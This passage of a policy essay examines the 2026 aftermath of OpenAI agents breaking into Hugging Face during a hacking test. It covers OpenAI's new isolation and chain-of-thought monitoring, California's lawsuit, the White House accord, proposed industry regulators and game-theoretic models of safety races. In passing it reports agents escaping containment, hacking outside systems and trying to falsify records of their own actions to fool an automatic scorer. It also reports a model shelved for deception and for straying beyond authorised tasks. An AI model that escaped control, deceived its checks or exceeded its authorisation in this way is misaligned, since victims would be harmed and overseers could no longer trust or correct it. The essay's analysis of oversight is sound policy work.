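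But the reviewers could not investigate the company's own conduct. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded what staff saw in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed them. The reviewers could therefore explain the agents' reasoning in detail, but not why people let the test continue.

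According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators would need to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete records, search the training data and interview staff to do a thorough investigation. The interviews would matter most for understanding the decision of 27 June, which access to the models could not explain.

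Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been its contact for METR and Redwood, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if that is true, whoever takes over as the contact will probably share less. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report a danger to managers or the authorities, but not for reporting it to an evaluator the company has invited in.

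### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype mainly responsible for the attack. It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest such run was still on hold in late August. It also built stronger isolation, with separate network controls so that the failure of one would not let a model escape. OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for training and tests that give tools such as a browser or a command line to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

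OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June might have been grounds for stopping the test, if the system had rated the alert as severe. The company is working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the stronger controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave no figure, and a company seeking credit has a reason to stress its sacrifice. But the claim is plausible, because monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise train models, and a paused run produces nothing. The cost also helps explain why a company might leave such controls out of its internal tests. Before July,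 OpenAI would have borne the whole cost of the controls, while much of the risk was an externality that fell on companies like Hugging Face.

### Why the state did not require a report

California's emergency office told legislators in August that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far less than the law requires for a catastrophe. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

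An incident can fall under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers even if no one is injured. KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out such deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. One could therefore argue that the incident qualified, since the agents did try to falsify records of their own actions. However, OpenAI says that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, that it found little evidence they tried to fool human reviewers, and that the records its monitors read stayed intact. The state's conclusion is defensible on those facts, although they come from the company that would have had to file the report.

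The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI then came forward. If the victim had been a small firm with no security team, there might have been no announcement to prompt anyone else to come forward. Other cases emerged slowly. An OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Australian health statistics on 18 June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026). The Australian government said the agent had obtained no personal information.

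### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general did not need SB 53 to act. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and others asked the company to preserve its documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

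On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The first prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The second lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

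Some of the case rests on facts OpenAI has already admitted, but the most serious claims are still allegations.

| Subject | What OpenAI acknowledges | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | It tested the models without protections that its products have | It knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight |
| Warnings | Some early signs could have led it to respond sooner | It ignored or missed them, in a culture that put growth before safety |
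| Promises | The models' behaviour fell well short of what it wants | Its assurances of strict control and constant oversight misled customers and the public |
| Other incidents | It has notified 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour | It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and refused to give details |

The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it. Without a definition, nobody can tell how many of those events resembled the attack on Hugging Face and how many were trivial. The complaint also says that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says instead that its own alert on 19 July began the investigation and that OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. The companies' messages and security logs should show which account is correct.

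Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint calls the same exchanges stonewalling and says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

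Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. ABC News reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, Google's into three companies and a Meta model into one. Google confirmed its cases only after a newspaper asked. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for Google and Meta, and it traced the Meta case to a fault in a test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers. Similar incidents at other companies do not excuse a failure by OpenAI to act, and the court will still have to consider what OpenAI knew in June.

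By early December the lawsuit was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on its claims. The deception claim looks more conventional, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because, if it succeeds, a judge might have to specify how a developer should isolate and monitor its tests. Courts can appoint experts, but an agency with its own engineers would be better able to write such rules and revise them as models change.

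### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require developers, while training and testing new models, to monitor them for serious incidents such as breaking into computers or obtaining confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

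On a generous reading, OpenAI wants its competitors to bear the same costs. It had already paid for stronger monitoring, and a rival that skipped it could train models faster and more cheaply. A common rule would remove that advantage.

A less generous reading is that OpenAI wants to make life harder for smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, made the point that a large company can absorb costs that its competitors may not be able to. How much this matters depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitoring system costs $20 million a year to build and staff, plus 5% of whatever a developer spends on computing. A company that spends $5 billion on computing would pay

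$20 million + 0.05 × $5 billion = $270 million, or 5.4% of its computing bill.

A company that spends $200 million would pay $30 million, or 15% of its spending. The difference comes entirely from the fixed cost, so shared monitoring tools would reduce it.

OpenAI's conduct fits both readings. It opposed the law when it would have added to the company's costs, and asked for more regulation once it was already paying those costs. It may also have learned something from the incident, or have wanted to reassure regulators and investors. Legislators don't have to decide which motive was strongest, because a rule can be useful even if the company proposing it stands to benefit.

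They do have to decide who the rule should cover. If it kept SB 53's revenue limit, it would spare most start-ups and fall on companies such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford it, so the fear of a barrier would be mostly misplaced. But a start-up below the limit could run the same kind of test with an equally capable model and do just as much harm to the owner of a hacked server. A limit based on what the model can do would match the danger more closely. OpenAI's own monitoring rule uses such a limit and applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

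The proposal also has a gap unrelated to competition. A duty to monitor doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act on an alert or report it to the state. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct explanation of where the activity came from and two weeks to stop the break-in. A law that required only monitoring would have left the same on-call staff to decide how to respond.

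## The White House commitment of September 2026 and industry plans for a regulator

While California investigated OpenAI, the federal government responded to the summer's incidents by asking companies for a commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia, which designs AI chips), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

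### Four layers of control

The commitment fits on one page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
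- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
- set up an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

No agency enforces the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The four points contain no deadline and no duty to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may never learn what the auditor found.

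An auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. As with the Illinois audits, a company that sets itself a low standard can therefore pass, for instance with a monitor designed to read only 1% of its agents' work.

The six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had an internal safety group and a board committee on 27 June, when its on-call staff let the hacking test continue. The outside auditor is probably the most valuable part of the accord, because an auditor might have asked who had the authority to stop a test.

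### The case for the accord and the case against it

Supporters of the accord argue that governments mostly lack the understanding of AI systems that companies have. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI has also advanced too quickly for earlier attempts to design a law to keep up. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered a House AI task force's proposals "rendered obsolete". The companies can revise the accord at their next meeting, while Congress might need years to revise a statute.

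In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The promise may also have more legal force than Trump's phrase suggests. California is suing OpenAI, claiming that the company's safety assurances misled the public. A state could bring the same kind of claim against a signatory that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls. The federal government seems less likely to do so. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, and Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles deceptive business practices.

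Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the opposing case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which Brookings published shortly before the signing. He was concerned with how to make AI companies decide in the public interest. The accord gives them little new reason to do so. A board committee is a good remedy when managers hide a problem from the company's owners, but a poor one when managers and owners both gain from a risk that falls on strangers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar point after the signing, saying that the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm.

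Wheeler and Pascal have the better argument about incentives, though the White House is more persuasive about expertise. But a lack of government expertise is a reason to hire experts or license private ones, and it doesn't justify rules without penalties.

The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the commitment a start.

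### The record of earlier promises

The White House had collected similar promises before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Biden on testing, security and sharing information. Eight more, including Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Of the six companies that signed in 2026, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the earlier commitments also had no exact plan for holding companies to them.

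Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and graded the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights against theft, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, and the other five averaged about 54%.

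These scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to safety. A company may protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, since the details can help attackers. Some of the signatories also had no frontier model to protect. The low scores still matter, because a promise that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on the company that made it.

Other assessments have been no more favorable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, published grades from a panel of outside experts on the safety practices of eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI were among those in the D range. The institute chose what to measure, so the ranking of companies is more informative than the letter grades.

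Companies have been better at keeping promises that anyone could easily check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the large American developers did so, some in the last few days before the deadline. The September 2026 accord, by contrast, does not require companies to publish a document and sets no deadline.

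This makes it hard to tell what the signatories have done since. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November might have happened without the accord. Several signatories made further promises in December, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These ten principles for responsible development followed a meeting with King Charles III. Huang, who signed the White House accord for Nvidia, had resigned as chief executive by 12 November, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The promise formally binds Nvidia, but it has only moral force, so whether the company keeps it depends heavily on the people who made it.

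### How companies want to be governed

Most of the leading developers say they want more than a promise, but they disagree about what else they want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies, including Microsoft's from 2023.

| Company | Who would check the models | Could anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
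| Anthropic | A new agency, plus independent assessors | Yes, if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a larger role | The proposal leaves this open |
| Google | A new body that the industry funds and the government supervises | No, the developer certifies its own model |
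| Meta | The government, working with partly trained models and company staff | No |

Anthropic's plan would give the government the clearest power over releases. It also covers a problem that the accord does not address. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who finds serious faults may lose the contract next year. Anthropic suggests assigning auditors at random, so that leniency wins them no extra business. But an agency that can block a release may use that power badly, as the government arguably did when its export order shut down Fable 5 in June.

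Google calls its proposed body the Federal AI Regulation Organization. A developer would certify its own model to this body before releasing a significantly more capable one, and established audit firms would visit the developer every year. At first, the auditors would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own stated process. This is a sensible way for audit firms to learn the work, but it has the same weakness as the accord's audits.

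OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports. It would leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. Its proposal is harder to judge than the others because it does not settle what should happen when CAISI finds a model dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway.

Meta's plan improves on the others in one way, by letting the government see a model while the company is still training it and so learn of a danger months earlier. But Zuckerberg rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make America lose its lead. Officials would then know about a danger but have no power to act, the situation that critics of SB 53 feared. Meta also says nothing about external audits.

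### A standards body without government oversight

Three of the companies are also planning their own oversight body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

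The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. FINRA works because the government backs it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration would soon agree on a similar arrangement, and warned that its success would depend on the details.

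Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The new body's likely tasks include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, deciding how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accrediting auditors. The planners have not settled whether it should run its own tests or leave them to CAISI. Its enforcement powers are also unclear (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

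As reported, the plan copies FINRA's industry funding but leaves out the law that makes FINRA effective. A developer that expects to fail an assessment could stay out. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly solved this problem, because a nuclear plant outside it would have struggled to get insurance. An AI body would need similar pressure to join, such as cloud companies or large customers refusing to deal with developers outside it.

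Accreditation, which means deciding who is competent to carry out the annual audits in Illinois, could prove the most important task. If the new body makes that decision, developers will help choose who may audit them. That would be risky unless a public agency could reject their choices.

Smaller companies worry about unfair competition. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The planners do not expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers at first, so the immediate harm to rivals may be small. But a seal of approval can hurt companies that cannot get one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described this fear in August, when the federal government was reportedly preparing a 30-day review of models that companies submitted. Developers of open-weight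 models did not know whether they could take part, and some thought customers would move to closed models that looked government-approved. Public oversight would help here too, because an excluded company could appeal to someone other than its competitors.

### Regulatory markets

There is an older proposal that would use private regulators without letting the industry run them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments should create a market in regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme works as follows:

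- The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
- It licenses several private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
- The law requires each developer to buy oversight from one of them, and lets the developer choose which.
- The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods.
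- The government checks the results, and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

One regulator might require live monitoring of every agent, while another might allow less monitoring in return for stronger isolation. If both approaches kept models from breaking into other people's computers, developers could choose the cheaper one. Elected governments would still decide how much harm is tolerable. The EU's high-risk rules partly leave that decision to standards committees.

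Google's plan comes closest to this among the companies' proposals, because the government would supervise the private body. But Google proposes only one body, so no competing body could show that a different method worked better. The planned Standards Authority is further from it, since companies would set the goals as well as the methods. California's SB 813 lets the state approve private assessors, but developers do not have to use one.

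Private regulators might compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by withdrawing licences, so the government must know which regulators are doing badly.

With rare disasters, that may take too long. Suppose two private regulators each oversee five developers. Under the careful regulator a developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and under the careless one a 2% chance. After five years each regulator has 25 company-years of experience, and the chances of a spotless record are

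0.99<sup>25</sup> ≈ 78% for the careful one and 0.98<sup>25</sup> ≈ 60% for the careless one.

There is nearly an even chance that both records would be free of accidents. The government would then have to judge private regulators by more frequent events, such as agents reaching the internet without permission. Regulatory markets therefore depend on near-miss reporting, which SB 53 mostly does not require.

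### Do promises lead to law or replace it?

Some people think voluntary rules are a step toward law. The Biden administration took this view in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Others think voluntary rules reduce the pressure for law, because politicians can cite them as a reason not to legislate.

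The first view explains much of what happened. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and share the results of safety tests. SB 53 later used the same threshold. Companies also wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before California, New York and the EU required them, so legislators had examples to copy. But voluntary rules did not ensure that legislators would act. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress never replaced it.

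Experiments support the second view. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes to protect the environment. All three groups became less supportive of strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Survey answers may not predict how people act when an AI agent has just hacked a government website. Still, the finding suggests that an accord with nearly all the leading developers is more likely than one company's promise to weaken support for a law.

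The long fight over federal *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law, tests both views. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, although every leading American developer except xAI had by then signed the 2023 commitments. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When the companies signed the accord, Congress was still deadlocked and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

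The Senate's vote is only modest evidence against the idea that promises easily displace law, because senators also wanted to protect state laws on matters such as child safety. States have also kept regulating since September. New York opened its register of large developers about six weeks after the signing, and California's governor announced plans for a stricter law the following week. Both states have Democratic governors, whom an accord with Trump was unlikely to reassure. In Washington, where the accord had a more receptive audience, the White House had already set aside its draft order and sent the companies away to write their own standards.

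The case for pre-emption is reasonable. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty different sets of rules would cost small companies more than large ones relative to their size. So far the differences are manageable. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, will usually meet California's as well. The differences could become much harder to manage if states began to require incompatible tests.

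The rules that a pre-emption law puts in place of state rules matter more than whether Congress passes such a law. OpenAI treats state laws as an interim step toward a national standard. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. A statute that only copied the accord's four layers would not meet that condition. If it also overrode state law, developers would no longer have to publish a safety framework in California or report an incident in New York.

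## Slowing down under competition

Until a law sets the pace of AI development, each developer decides whether to wait for its safeguards to catch up. Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage when rivals are close. Safety frameworks have addressed this problem from the start, and companies have gradually given themselves more freedom to keep up with competitors.

### Promises to pause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with good values that came close to building human-level AI before it did (quoted in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

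Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent. A revision in October 2024 widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

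In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still promised to delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead. But when several companies are close together, each can honestly say it has no such lead, so none has to delay.

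OpenAI had added its own clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 framework that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

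These clauses have some justification, since one company's safeguards protect few people once a rival's model gives the same dangerous help. But every company can reason this way. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 0.5% chance of contributing to a disaster with safeguards and a 2% chance without them. A company that drops its safeguards adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the total risk, which may look small beside the risk its rivals have already added. Once all five have dropped them, the chance of at least one disaster has risen from about 2.5% to almost 10%. OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the worst company slows this decline, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify such changes, but they don't need anyone's permission to make them.

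### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each must decide whether to take a costly precaution, such as two months of extra testing. The numbers are invented and represent how well each company does, counting profits, reputation and its own losses from accidents.

| | Company B takes the precaution | Company B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A takes the precaution** | A gets 80, B gets 80 | A gets 50, B gets 90 |
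| **Company A skips it** | A gets 90, B gets 50 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

A does better by skipping the precaution whatever B does. A gets 90 instead of 80 if B takes the precaution, and 60 instead of 50 if B skips it. The same is true for B, so both skip it and get 60 each, although each would have got 80 if both had taken it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With these numbers, it doesn't help for A to trust B. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will take the precaution. A can then expect

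80*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 30*p* from taking it, and

90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 30*p* from skipping it.

Skipping is worth 10 more whatever *p* is, so even a chief executive who is certain that the rival will be careful has a reason to cheat. A joint promise with no consequences for breaking it therefore changes nothing in a single round, however sincerely the companies make it.

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the general form of this game and five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared gain from being careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss when everybody cheats. They point out that drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They explain that regulation, liability and customers have made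 unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

The game leaves a lot out. Precautions come in degrees, companies misjudge each other, and sometimes the second company to enter a market does better than the first. The table also shows only the outcomes for the two companies. They could settle on a level of safety that suits them both and still impose far too much risk on everyone else.

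### Changing the payoffs

A binding rule that requires the precaution, and that both companies obey, removes the option of skipping it. Each company then gets 80, which is more than it got without the rule, and neither has to trust the other's good intentions. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a rule requiring a precaution that it doesn't take voluntarily.

A fine that is certain works if it is larger than the 10 points a company gains by skipping the precaution. With a fine of 20, skipping brings 70 instead of 90 when the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 60 when it isn't, so taking the precaution is better in both cases. But authorities don't catch everyone. If they catch half of those who skip, the fine has to be more than 20, since half of 20 is only 10. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 100. Wrongly fining careful companies also weakens the effect. If inspectors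 catch half of those who skip but also fine one careful company in ten, the fine must exceed 25, because skipping then raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points.

If each point in the game were worth $10 million, skipping the precaution would bring in $100 million, while SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is only $1 million.

Verification also lets each company make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose outside evaluators work inside both companies and would report a skipped test before the company that skipped it gained anything. Each company can then say it will be careful as long as the other is. The choice is now between 80 each if both are careful and 60 each if neither is, so both companies prefer to be careful.

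If evaluators discover cheating only afterwards, the cheater gains a temporary advantage, and whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose one company's cheating ends cooperation for good, and each round has a one-in-two chance of being followed by another. The companies can then expect two rounds. Staying careful is worth 2 × 80 = 160, while cheating in the first round is worth 90 plus, on average, one more round at 60, or 150, so staying careful is better. If the chance of another round is only one in four, staying careful is worth about 107 and cheating 110. The two choices are equal when the chance is one in three. If the cheating takes one round longer to discover, that threshold rises to about 58%.

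Askell and colleagues worried that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game played only once. A company that expects to win a decisive advantage next year has little reason to care about its reputation for cooperation in five years. So cooperation is hardest to sustain when companies expect AI to improve fastest, which is also when precautions matter most.

Amodei hopes to change the payoffs without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals adopt those practices to compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the game, a reputation for care worth 15 points would raise the payoffs for taking the precaution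 from 80 to 95 and from 50 to 65, making it the better choice whatever the rival did.

This strategy can work for practices that recruits notice and that require little sacrifice, but it is harder to believe that its benefits could make up for a year's delay. Amodei also concedes that it works better for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, and that the practices at Anthropic's own "top" are still woefully inadequate.

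### The delays of autumn 2026

Developers have held models back despite competition. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. ABC News reports that the model was also much better at completing tasks, so OpenAI gave up a stronger product. OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models that month, the day after revealing that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

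Both decisions came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, while state attorneys general were asking questions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

Anthropic took longer to act, but it had no incident of its own to answer for that month. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress across the industry because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense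 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argued that researchers could learn a great deal with an extra year or two.

Besides the pause on general releases while Anthropic improved its misuse filters, he announced three measures at the end of November:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.
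- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

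Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think their forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. It is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still invent better methods, improve existing models and use those models to help with the work.

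The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than a delay to one training run, although it sounds more modest, because it recurs with every new model and slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact figures.

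Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the matter if the company lets them publish what they see. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them.

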